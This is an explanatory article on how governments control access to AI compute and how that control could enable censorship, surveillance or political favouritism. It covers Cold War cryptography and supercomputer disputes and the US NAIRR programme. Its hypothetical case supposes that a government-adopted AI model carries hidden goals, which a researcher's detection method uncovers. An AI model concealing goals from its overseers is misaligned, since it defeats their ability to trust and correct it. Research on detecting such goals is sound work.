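# Government control of AI compute and the risks of censorship, surveillance and political misuse of research access

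## How governments gain control over AI research through compute

Compute is the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that people use to train, run and study artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Large AI experiments need more of it than most researchers own, so researchers depend on companies, universities or governments for access. Governments can gain control over that access by buying supercomputers and lending scientists time on them, paying for access to other people's machines, regulating private data centres and restricting the trade in chips. They mostly use these powers for ordinary purposes, such as supporting science or keeping military technology from rivals. But officials could also use them to stop research they dislike, monitor the people who do it, or give political allies computing time.

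### Why chips can be withheld

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust gradually as they process training data. Each arithmetic operation is called a FLOP, and the size of a training run is usually measured in total FLOPs. Most of the chips that do this work are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once. Computing power is often compared to that of the H100, a GPU from the US company Nvidia that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in AI training.

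The size of a run follows from the number of chips, their speed, the running time and the share of peak speed that they reach in practice. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study with the research group Epoch AI, assume 40% for that last figure. A thousand H100s running for 30 days (2.6 million seconds) then deliver

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP.

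Four H100s would need more than twenty years for the same job.

AI also requires data and algorithms, but governments have much less control over these because anyone can copy a dataset or program once it has been posted online. A chip, by contrast, is in one place and can run only a limited number of jobs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four properties that make chips a practical point of control. Large clusters use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Owners can deny users access. Officials can count chips and measure their output. Only a few firms can carry out some of the steps in making them. Control over chips becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because the same result then takes fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues add that some small, specialised models could be dangerous with very little compute.

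### Which research needs a lot of compute

Much computing research needs little computing power. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) describe a range from theory and small-team software to experiments that need special hardware and technical staff. Language research is mostly near the low end of this range. Among the 2025 conference papers that gave a GPU count, 35.9% used one or two GPUs and 11.7% used nine or more, according to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026). However, about half of that year's papers gave no count, and the figures exclude experiments that nobody could afford to run.

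Safety research, meaning work to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, also varies widely in how much compute it needs. A mathematician can analyse a training method on paper, and a student can study a small model on one GPU. Testing whether a safety technique still works on a large model requires running that model many times and perhaps retraining it. Inside companies, this work competes with all other projects for chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that gives 50% of its compute to making models more capable, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. Gan assumed the 5% figure and did not measure it.

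Gan also points out that safety research is hard to tell from capability research, and that honest safety work can make models more capable. A public official who must sort proposals into the two groups therefore has wide discretion, and a rejected applicant will struggle to prove the classification wrong.

### Five ways to gain control

Governments can control AI research most directly by owning the computers it runs on, because the owner decides who can use them. In June 2026, US national laboratories ran three of the world's five publicly verified exascale computers (machines that perform at least a billion billion calculations per second), according to the Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest* (2026).

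A government that owns little computing hardware can also pay universities or cloud companies for machine time and set the terms on which researchers get it. ACCESS, a US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme, works roughly this way. It approves small amounts of time quickly for first projects and larger amounts after competitive review.

Governments can regulate computers that they neither own nor pay for. They may require licences for large data centres. They may also set a reporting threshold, which requires developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than a given amount of compute. Know-your-customer rules require cloud companies to verify who rents their computers. Sastry and colleagues favour some use of these tools but warn that badly designed ones threaten privacy and concentrate power.

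Export controls let a government restrict access to compute in other countries. They matter because the alternatives to the restricted chips are weak. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei, the leading source of AI computing power in China, will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026. Smugglers still get chips past the controls. They moved more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, according to one estimate that its authors call very uncertain.

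Lastly, officials may informally ask a company to restrict researchers' access to compute. A company that wants government contracts, export licences or a grid connection for its next data centre has reasons to agree, and the conversation may leave no written decision for a researcher to challenge. Requests to a few cloud providers could have a wide effect. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable models, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from a handful of providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

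### One project, six points of control

Suppose a researcher at a mid-sized university has a method for detecting hidden goals in AI models. It works on small models, and she wants to try it on a large one that anyone can download and that her government has adopted for its offices. She needs 256 GPUs for six weeks, or about 258,000 GPU-hours, but her department has only eight GPUs. She applies for public compute, which is computing power that a government owns, pays for or arranges, and offers to researchers.

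Programmes check a researcher's eligibility before anyone reads her proposal. Their rules differ widely, even within one country. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) lists 87 academic clusters, of which ten serve only particular research groups, twelve generally require a peer-reviewed proposal and nine grant access on a simple request. Formal eligibility does not guarantee much access. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of users of the shared national machines and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

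Officials can also limit access by topic. The project index in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists Spain's planned 1HealthAI supercomputer as intended for fields such as genomics, pharmaceuticals and environmental health. A general AI safety project has no obvious place there. If a proposal's topic fits, experts in the field judge its scientific quality (merit review). Officials choose the topics before this review, and afterwards they often choose which of the well-scored proposals receive an allocation, a set amount of computing time. Competition gives them more freedom in that second choice, because the more good proposals a programme must turn down, the less it needs to explain any one refusal. The share of proposals that the NSF funded fell from 26% to 19% in fiscal year 2025. Those were grants rather than computing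 time, but the effect would be similar.

If a researcher's application for compute succeeds, the operator checks her identity, nationality and affiliations before opening an account. A programme with export-controlled chips has sound reasons for this vetting. The danger is that "affiliations" can mean a campaign group as well as a foreign military institute.

Her work now produces records of who ran what on the computer, when, and how much computing time it took. Operators need these records to divide computing time among users, trace faults and catch intruders. Cloud providers can distinguish training a model from ordinary use, according to research that Gan cites. Such signals reveal little about a project's purpose, but file names, stored code and the original proposal, which the same programme holds, reveal much more.

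Six weeks is not enough, as is often the case, so she asks for a renewal. The programme can refuse without accusing her of anything. Refusal at this stage does the programme little harm but could hurt her badly, since half an experiment may be worth nothing. The whole programme may also lapse, because the NSF award that supports ACCESS ends in 2027.

The government can exert control one last time when she releases her results. The agreement she signed might require only a line of thanks, or it might require prepublication review, which means submitting her research to an official body before publishing it. Suppose she has found that the government's chosen model does have hidden goals. A reviewer could fairly ask her to withhold details that would help an attacker, but could also block the whole paper because it embarrasses a ministry, and cite the same security rule.

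### Three harms, and ordinary priority-setting

Every funder turns down good work. A ministry may put cancer, batteries or Spanish-language AI first, and AI safety may lose out for a year or a decade without anyone having done wrong. In ordinary priority-setting, officials announce the priorities in advance, apply them to everyone, can defend them in terms of public benefit, and leave researchers free to do other work with funding from elsewhere.

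Censorship means blocking research or its publication because of what the work might find or say. In the imagined case, officials would be censoring if they dropped the project after learning which model it tests, or suppressed the paper. The clearest form is viewpoint discrimination, where the government treats research differently depending on the opinion it expresses. For example, officials might approve a study that praises the model but reject one that criticises it, even though both cover the same topic with the same methods. A narrow, temporary delay to protect people from a real security flaw is different, provided that a favourable study would have been delayed in the same way.

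Surveillance becomes a harm when someone uses vetting files or usage data to find out which researchers are studying an unwelcome subject, whom they work with, or what they are about to publish. Keeping logs and checking them for stolen passwords do not count. Surveillance can do damage even if no one is refused access, because people who expect to be watched choose safer topics.

Political misuse rewards allies or punishes critics, and may have nothing to do with the content of the research. For example, a researcher could lose her renewal of computing time because her university's president criticised a minister, even though no one objected to her findings. Favouring some applicants is not misuse in itself. The NSF's EPSCoR programme directs extra support to certain US states under a standing, public rule. People can dispute the politics of such a rule, but giving computing time to a minister's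 supporters outside the rules is misuse.

One harm can lead to another, as when a government uses usage data to identify critics and then denies them renewals. Officials can also disguise these abuses as research priorities. A rejected applicant can rarely tell from the letter why she was turned down. To find out, someone has to compare reviewers' scores with the awards, check when the rules changed, and see what happened to similar projects by other people.

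A government's priorities can also narrow research even if it refuses no projects. Allen and Taufer suggest that universities may hire and build in fields that attract funding, and that academics may study what is fundable rather than what they think is most important. They raise this as a concern to investigate and do not accuse anyone of censorship. The effect on a neglected subject may still resemble a ban if the government has the only machines large enough to study it.

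### Who owns AI compute

Governments own little AI compute. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. Mixed ownership accounts for the rest. The public share includes universities, so governments alone hold less than that.

Epoch AI searched company announcements, news reports and existing rankings for clusters of AI chips, then added up each system's theoretical peak performance. The systems it found make up only 10–20% of world capacity. Because governments publicise their machines more than companies do, the true public share is probably lower than 15%. It has probably fallen since, because Epoch AI calculated that public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year and private capacity 2.7-fold. At those rates, the public share would be below 10% by the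 end of 2026.

Epoch AI has since retired that dataset. A newer one starts from chip sales and assigns the chips to owners using company accounts and analysts' estimates.

| | Pilz and colleagues | Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Clusters found in public records | Leading AI chips sold in recent years |
| Date | March 2025 | End of 2025 |
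| Companies | About 80% | Five US companies: 71% |
| Governments and universities | About 15% | No separate figure |
| United States | About 75%, by location | At least 71%, by owner |
| China | About 15%, by location | Just over 5%, by owner |

The two figures for China differ partly because one covers machines inside the country and the other covers chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels, which excludes smuggled chips. In the older count, the European Union had about 50,000 H100-equivalents and the United States had 850,000. Neither source breaks down each country's compute by government, company and university ownership, so the figures for China don't show how much the state owns.

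The newer figures suggest that governments outside China own at most roughly a quarter of AI compute. The five companies Epoch AI counts (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and Chinese buyers together hold about 76%, and the remainder also includes universities outside China, smaller cloud firms and ordinary businesses. CNAS counts 185 state-backed projects, and governments announced more data centres, supercomputers and similar projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024. According to Epoch AI, projects backed by governments outside the United States made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of them.

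A government with a small fraction of the world's chips could have a great deal of say over AI research done outside companies, because that fraction can be a large share of the compute available to independent researchers. In a 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite, a typical academic in AI could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can cost more than a university can pay, according to Pilz and colleagues. A researcher who needs 256 GPUs realistically has to rely on a public programme or a company's goodwill, and the company may have built the model she wants to test. This lack of alternatives is also the best argument for public compute.

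## Cryptography grants and university supercomputers, 1975 to 1989

In the mid-1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own, began trying to influence which cryptography researchers the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded. Ten years later, defence officials tried to keep Soviet-bloc scientists off supercomputers that the NSF was buying for universities. In both disputes, security officials sought control over unclassified research through the agency that funded it.

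### The NSA and the NSF's grants

Cryptography, the design of codes that keep messages secret, was almost entirely government work until banks and other businesses began sending valuable data between computers. By 1975 the NSF was funding academics in the field. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that the NSA tried to stop these grants that year, claiming that it alone had authority to fund such research. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) gives a milder version: a grant holder asked the NSF whether the NSA had that authority. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for the claim, and the grants continued.

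In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. Until then, two people who wanted to write in code first had to exchange a secret key. In the new scheme, each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key that decrypts it. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced a working system, RSA. It works because a computer can easily multiply two very large prime numbers but cannot feasibly recover them from the product.

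The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or would learn from published papers that their existing codes were weak. It also worried that new theory could shorten the life of American systems already in use. Some equipment from soon after the Second World War was still in service, and the NSA was working on codes meant to last until 2030. Wallerstein notes that secrecy also carried a security risk, because businesses without strong codes would be easier for foreign agents to sabotage.

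In the spring of 1977 two NSA officials visited John Pasta, who ran computer research at the NSF. The NSF agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, provided the NSA gave reasons whenever it recommended rejection. The NSF kept the final decision. According to Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1998), an internal NSA history later declassified, Pasta believed academic freedom was at stake and refused to give the NSA any control over grants.

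Pierce concluded that the NSA had gained control of NSF cryptography funding anyway. That seems too strong, because the NSF went on to fund work the NSA opposed. But the condition mattered, because the NSF could not have weighed a secret objection that came without reasons, and an applicant could never have learned whether it concerned a real danger.

Reviewing proposals was also a poor way to find dangerous research. The NSA had seen Rivest's application for the grant that funded RSA and had not objected. According to an NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford University's magazine, the proposal was worded too generally for the agency to "spot the threat". Rivest had not yet invented RSA when he applied.

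### The arms-export letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society he belonged to. He said that US arms-export rules covered cryptography, and that the society and its authors could be prosecuted for publishing papers on the subject or presenting them at a symposium that October. He read the rules to mean that telling foreigners about a code, like exporting a weapon, required a government licence. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* found out that he worked for the NSA.

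A Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. Johnson agrees, but adds that Meyer had been promoting the same idea inside the NSA, which was considering it along with other ways to stop cryptography from going public. The letter was not an official threat, but the researchers were right to suspect that the agency was interested in making one.

Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he and his students could go ahead. Schwartz thought publication was legal. Hellman remembered him saying that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Schwartz advised against letting two of the students present their own papers, because the university might find it harder to justify paying students' legal bills. The two stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them, and none of them was prosecuted.

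In a 1978 internal memorandum, Justice Department lawyers found that using the export rules to hold back private cryptography research was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops speech before it happens. The opinion was not binding, and no court had ruled on the question. Pierce reached the same conclusion, partly because the rules did not guarantee authors a hearing before a judge. But he thought Congress could constitutionally pass a narrower law for prepublication review.

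The government had clearer legal authority over patents. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or risk two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office did not explain the order, say how long it would last or tell him whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. These were the clearest cases of suppression in the dispute. Officials lifted both orders later that year, after protests and wide press coverage.

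Admiral Bobby Inman, who became NSA director in July 1977, first tried to get new powers from Congress. His staff drafted a bill for a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison terms of up to five years for violators. Johnson calls the bill "basically dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter White House wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control over technology.

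### Adleman's grant and voluntary review

In 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He said that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two men seek NSA funding instead. Adleman protested, fearing that the NSA would classify his work if it funded it.

The NSF gave him the grant that December on the condition that he report any results that might need classification, let the NSF review them before publication, and wait up to sixty days for a decision. The NSF could not classify anything itself, so it would pass the material to an agency that could. MIT objected to these terms for Rivest's grant, partly because its cryptographers already sent their papers to the NSA when they sent them to colleagues for comment. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after MIT and the NSF negotiated different wording.

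The NSF had resisted the NSA's attempt to take over the research but accepted a form of prepublication review. Such a condition is easier to defend in law than a general ban because researchers agree to it when they take public money. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1988 that no court had yet published a decision on prepublication review clauses in university grants and contracts.

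Inman had meanwhile begun talking to academics. At his urging, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was needed.

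They recommended instead that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would return them promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals were free to ignore the result, which was an important protection because the government would appoint the whole committee.

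Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the plan. He warned that it could be a first step towards compulsory review, and that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge useful for real code systems. The NSF's own advisory committee on mathematics and computing opposed it too. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* (1981), the committee wanted researchers only to inform the NSA of their results, leaving the agency to take legal action if it wanted to stop publication.

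By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two. Wallerstein reports that both cases were settled to everyone's satisfaction, but does not say what changed in the papers. Johnson also reports very few requests for changes, and says the NSA helped Shamir get a secrecy order lifted from a patent application. On this evidence, review did little harm to the papers researchers submitted. The count leaves out papers that researchers withheld from the NSA or decided not to write.

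The NSA was not fully satisfied either, because it worried that a major breakthrough could reach a journal's reviewers before its own staff had read the paper. The arrangement lasted about ten years until, as Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs, it "fell apart" because cryptography had found so many uses. He said that foreign governments had adopted strong codes more slowly than he had feared, and that he would now put more weight on getting good encryption into use quickly. The NSA has remained concerned about open research since the arrangement ended, and in 2026 it reportedly asked two AI companies to pause their cryptography work.

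### The supercomputer access clause

Early in 1985 the NSF announced that it would spend $200 million on supercomputer centres at Cornell, the University of Illinois, the University of California at San Diego and a site near Princeton run by twelve universities. A supercomputer then meant a machine that performed more than 100 million operations per second. Each cost over $10 million, there were fewer than 150 in the world, and few academics had used one.

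The universities expected to control access themselves, but the contracts they received required them to turn away citizens of the Soviet bloc, China and other countries covered by the export-control laws. It is unclear who was behind the clause. *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*, in Physics Today, reports that the NSF added it on its own, knowing that other agencies were preparing a national policy. NSF officials quoted in *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers*, a 1985 newspaper report, attributed the wording to the Defense Department.

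Cornell, Illinois and the Princeton group refused to sign. Their negotiators said that the foreign scholars were in the country legally and that the centres would do no classified work. They also objected to policing their own colleagues and students. Stanford had taken the same position in 1982, when it cancelled a visit by Nikolay Umnov, a Soviet robotics expert, rather than enforce State Department restrictions on him.

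The NSF then offered a milder clause, under which each centre would follow whatever national policy the government eventually adopted. San Diego, where a private company had negotiated the contract, accepted this. So did the Princeton group, which kept the right to withdraw if the policy infringed academic freedom. Illinois and Cornell still objected, and Physics Today reported in September 1985 that the NSF had dropped the requirement for them. Three months later the magazine reported that every contract contained a reminder about future policy, so the two universities may have won less than the September report suggested.

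### The government's case for restricting access

Supercomputers were useful for designing nuclear weapons, tracking submarines and breaking codes, and experts generally believed that the Soviet Union had no supercomputers. A visiting scientist might therefore use one on an American campus to run a military calculation that no machine at home could handle, or learn enough to help build a similar machine.

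Even civilian research could be sensitive. In *Curb on Campus Computers* (Sanger, 1985), Pentagon official Donald Goldstein said that Soviet scientists had asked American colleagues for computer time to model the atmosphere after a nuclear war. He was reluctant to help because such a model could also reveal how a nuclear explosion would affect a target in the United States. His colleague Stephen Bryen argued that letting Soviet scientists use supercomputers on American soil would defeat the export controls that kept the machines from being sold to the Soviet Union.

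Officials also had a secret diplomatic reason. The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of declassified papers from an interagency group, describes an agreement with Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers. Both governments would sell the machines abroad only if buyers denied access to people from communist countries subject to Western export controls. West Germany was also part of the arrangement. Japan had already refused about three dozen visa applications on these grounds, while the United States had no equivalent rule at home. American officials feared that they could not hold other countries to a restriction that American universities did not follow.

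The evidence of misuse was much weaker. According to the same papers, scientists from the restricted countries had already used American supercomputers for hundreds of hours. Some officials thought this was enough time for important military work, but the papers cite no case of it. The group generally agreed that visitors were unlikely to run such work if they expected to be watched. The Energy Department and the White House science office complained that nobody had briefed them on the threat and that the facts were not well developed, although the Energy Department had helped negotiate the agreement with Japan.

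Academics doubted that a Soviet scientist would expose a secret project by running it on an American computer, or could get enough computer time to finish it. The NSF checked the names of 700 lead researchers against State Department records and found two (about 0.3%) whom the policy might exclude, both Czech citizens. The check did not cover students or other members of the researchers' teams.

In August 1985, the interagency group discussed three ways to control access to university and private machines. The government could ban the restricted visitors outright through their visas, ban them with exceptions, or let them run approved projects under supervision. The group decided to open talks with universities by proposing the full ban. It also agreed to treat the NSF centres as private, which exempted them from the stricter, simpler ban that most agencies wanted for the government's own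 machines.

### Monitoring instead of a ban

Erich Bloch, the NSF's director, tried to prevent a ban by offering tight security. He promised locked computer rooms, passwords and 24-hour staffing, according to Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers* (December 1985). The centres would also record each person's use to the millisecond and report it to project leaders and the NSF. Anyone who used more time than their work seemed to need would attract attention. Bloch expected "loyal American scientists" to be especially alert if that person came from the Soviet bloc.

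Bloch also proposed making lists of all users, including Americans who were not suspected of anything, available to intelligence agencies. His plan could have let nearly everyone keep access, while a nationality ban would have excluded a handful of people. It is not clear whether the agencies ever received the lists.

In November 1985 the American Physical Society became the first professional body to oppose the restrictions publicly. Its council accepted that the government could classify information essential to national defence. But it called limits on access to unclassified university facilities an "unprecedented intrusion into institutional academic freedom", and said universities must be free to choose researchers on academic grounds. It also argued that the limits would damage American research and eventually the country's technological lead.

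Some people suspected a political motive for the access clause. About 2,100 senior scientists had signed petitions refusing to work on President Reagan's missile-defence programme, and Cornell, Princeton and Illinois were centres of the protest. Physics Today noted that the administration was aware of this. However, none of the published papers connects the petitions to the clause, which also applied to San Diego and had security reasons behind it.

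All four centres were running by early 1986, and the NSF had added a fifth in Pittsburgh. That May, *U.S. Seeking to Limit Access Of Soviets to Computer Data* (Schrage, 1986) reported that the Pentagon had recently ruled against letting Soviet scientists use supercomputers in the United States. But the Pentagon did not run the NSF centres, and the government still had no agreed policy for them.

The dispute widened in October 1986, when the national security adviser, John Poindexter, called for new controls on "sensitive" information in computer systems, even if unclassified. According to Physics Today's *Making waves* (January 1987), Pentagon officials said the policy covered the NSF. The NSF replied that it had given up ownership of the supercomputers and no longer controlled them or their output. Another interagency panel was still studying who should have access. The administration later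 decided against a new category of sensitive but unclassified information, according to The Scientist's *Fight Looms Over Control Of U.S. Data*. It is unclear whether the panel ever settled who should have access.

### NSDD-189 and the limits of classification

While officials were arguing about supercomputers, Reagan signed a broader policy on scientific secrecy, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It followed several years of government pressure on scientific meetings. At a 1982 optics conference that Soviet scientists planned to attend, for example, speakers withdrew about a hundred papers after Defense Department officials questioned them. Many of the papers later became public.

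The directive drew on a 1982 National Academies report from a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The panel found that the Soviet Union was acquiring much American technology, but universities and open research contributed little to the loss. It accepted some contract restrictions for a few sensitive "gray areas" between open and classified work. Reagan's directive left out this middle category.

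NSDD-189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), applies to fundamental research, which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. These results were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required controlling information from federally funded fundamental research, the government was to classify it.

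This gave researchers a clearer rule. Only an official with the legal power to do so can classify research, and the agency must then pay for secure rooms and cleared staff, so it has a reason to classify sparingly. An informal warning or a vague contract clause costs it almost nothing. Agencies could still review projects for possible classification while the work was under way, and the national security adviser reminded them in a covering memorandum that they could also use other laws to control unclassified information. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes academics' relief at the directive and then the discovery of this loophole.

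NSDD-189 also left the supercomputer dispute open, because it covers the information that research produces and not who may use a machine, which was the subject of the access clause. A government could leave every result unclassified and still refuse a scientist the computing time needed to get one. The directive was still in force in 2001, according to COGR, an association of research universities, and the Defense Department has since reaffirmed it.

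### Why the restrictions failed or softened

The First Amendment protected researchers most when officials wanted to stop them from publishing. It made the arms-export threat hard to carry out, even though no judge had ruled on it. It gave less protection to researchers who wanted government money or computers. The NSF's chief lawyer, Charles Herz, said the agency would have to enforce a supercomputer policy if the president signed one.

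The universities' refusal probably defeated the original access clause. The NSF needed them to run its centres, and it backed down within weeks. The universities that held out longest also appear to have got better terms. Cornell's threat to leave the project was believable, because around the same time it turned down $10 million that Congress had set aside for its supercomputer centre without the usual merit review. The universities also had allies inside the government, including NSF officials who thought the danger was exaggerated.

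Other sources of money mattered in both disputes. Adleman could refuse the NSA's offer because the NSF was willing to pay. A university that rejected the NSF's terms would have had to find millions of dollars elsewhere, though some was available. In Pittsburgh, universities, the state and industry contributed $34 million alongside the NSF's $36 million. Arthur Kusinski, another NSF lawyer, said the federal government could do little about access to a centre without federal money, apart from denying or limiting visas.

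Cheap equipment helped the cryptographers more than the supercomputer users. A competent mathematician could do much of the work on codes, and the RSA inventors received 7,000 requests for their report, so their ideas soon spread too widely to be withdrawn. Supercomputers were still rare in 1985, but at least seventeen were already open to American academics and a few companies rented out time, so a ban at the NSF centres alone would have left obvious gaps. Pentagon and White House officials responded by seeking a policy for every supercomputer in the country. There is little sign that cheaper machines had changed their minds by 1987.

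The NSA's influence over cryptography grants also depended on which agency controlled the money. The Office of Naval Research had helped pay for RSA, and Inman asked its director to clear future cryptography grants with the NSA. The Navy agreed to the kind of arrangement that Pasta had refused at the NSF.

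## The US National AI Research Resource, 2020 to 2026

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), run by the NSF, gives researchers computing time, data and AI models, some from federally funded centres and some from companies. Nobody has documented officials refusing a NAIRR project for political reasons. But officials choose the themes that determine which proposals get priority, and they changed those themes twice in under two years.

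### From task force to operations centre

NAIRR began with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which told the NSF and the White House science office to set up a task force to study whether and how the country should build a shared resource for AI research. According to the NSF, Congress required the task force to have twelve technical experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations. They included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and Andrew Moore, a vice president at Google Cloud.

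The NAIRR Task Force's plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (January 2023), proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. Most of it, $2.25 billion, would pay for computing, data and other resources in three rounds, two years apart, to keep the equipment reasonably current. Central operations would cost $55–65 million a year, and an outside evaluator another $5 million.

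President Biden ordered a NAIRR pilot in October 2023, and the NSF opened it in January 2024. Two years after the task force reported, Congress still had not passed a law authorising NAIRR, and the NSF was paying for it from its existing budget, according to The National CIO Review's *NSF's New AI Center to Broaden Research Access*.

The pilot continued after the change of administration in 2025. It had been due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, but President Trump's AI Action Plan called for a "lean and sustainable" operation to continue it. FedScoop reported that NAIRR stayed a priority even as the administration cancelled hundreds of other NSF awards.

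In September 2025 the NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre, offering up to $35 million over five years in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). That averages at most $7 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the task force thought central operations would need. The comparison is inexact because teams with separate NSF funding still do part of the work.

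A year later the NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would lead the new centre, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. By then NAIRR had supported more than 800 research projects, up from about 600 at its second anniversary.

### Who supplies the computing

At the start, companies and foundations made pledges of support. Those that the NSF lists with a dollar value total about $57 million, including $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million from Microsoft. The NSF gives no dollar value for other pledges, including one of a million GPU-hours, or for the federal contributions, so the companies' share of the total cannot be calculated from its list.

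The federally supported machines are small by the standards of the AI industry. In January 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) listed machines with a total of 1,360 H100-class chips, along with many older ones. Pilz and colleagues counted the equivalent of 850,000 H100s in the United States in 2025. A researcher who needs 256 GPUs for six weeks would occupy nearly a fifth of NAIRR's federally supported H100-class chips. She would also compete with users from outside NAIRR, because ACCESS allocates time on some of the same machines.

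Donated computing has been less dependable. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a September 2025 training presentation (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), marked the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause". All three were still paused in January 2026. Researchers may have used up what the companies had promised, but $24 million of Nvidia's pledge was for time on its cloud.

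Donors can also choose the subjects they support, and companies are entitled to do so when they give away their own resources. Anthropic offered ten climate change researchers access to its Claude model. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts. In 2025 Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in credits for drug discovery, new materials and chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* (2025).

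### The task force's safeguards

The task force wanted an independent organisation outside government to run NAIRR from day to day. Senior officials from several agencies would set its strategy, so that no single agency could direct NAIRR toward its own mission, and a small federal office would supervise the operator. Outside experts would advise on science, technology and ethics, and a committee of users would represent researchers.

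The Ethics Advisory Board would have had the widest role. Its members, including experts in privacy and civil rights, would examine how researchers used AI and data, help the operator prevent violations, and handle complaints. The board and the operator would also write and publish criteria for judging how each proposal would affect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Every user would take annual training in these subjects. A public register would list each project's team, data, methods and expected results.

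The NAIRR Task Force designed most of these safeguards to protect the public from careless or harmful research, and they would have done less to protect researchers from officials. An ethics review could stop someone from misusing medical records, but officials could also cite a vaguely worded ethics rule to refuse unpopular work. The task force's plan for allocating computing time gave rejected applicants no way to appeal.

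The plan also allowed some computing time to be awarded outside the operator's peer review. Federal agencies would receive a share and have latitude in how they awarded it. The operator's leaders could give out another 5–10% at their own discretion. The task force had in mind emergencies such as COVID-19, when waiting for a quarterly review panel would take too long.

### Critics of the plan

Some of NAIRR's earliest critics thought it would strengthen the large technology companies. In October 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), which study the social effects of technology, urged the task force to reconsider the whole idea. They argued that only these companies could supply enough computing, so a programme meant to reduce researchers' dependence on them would pay them public money and make them harder to regulate. They pointed out that Stanford's John Etchemendy, a leading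 supporter of NAIRR, had said it would be "a huge mistake" to build something like a supercomputer centre, because it would soon be obsolete.

The two institutes also thought the task force defined AI research too narrowly. Legal scholars, historians and community groups need little computing power to study AI's effects, so a programme built around computing would do little for them. The institutes wanted the money to go to scholarships and neglected fields instead. They also said the plan gave too little weight to discrimination and environmental damage, and that talk of a technological cold war served the companies and the defence industry. They asked for a pause until the government had worked out how to protect personal data.

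AI Now has remained sceptical. Its co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, questioned the pilot's goals in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024). Supporters from Stanford had already answered such objections in an opinion article in The Hill. They wanted the government to buy researchers time on commercial clouds in the short term while building a public cloud for the long term. They also disagreed with free-market critics, who thought companies should provide the cloud credits without government involvement.

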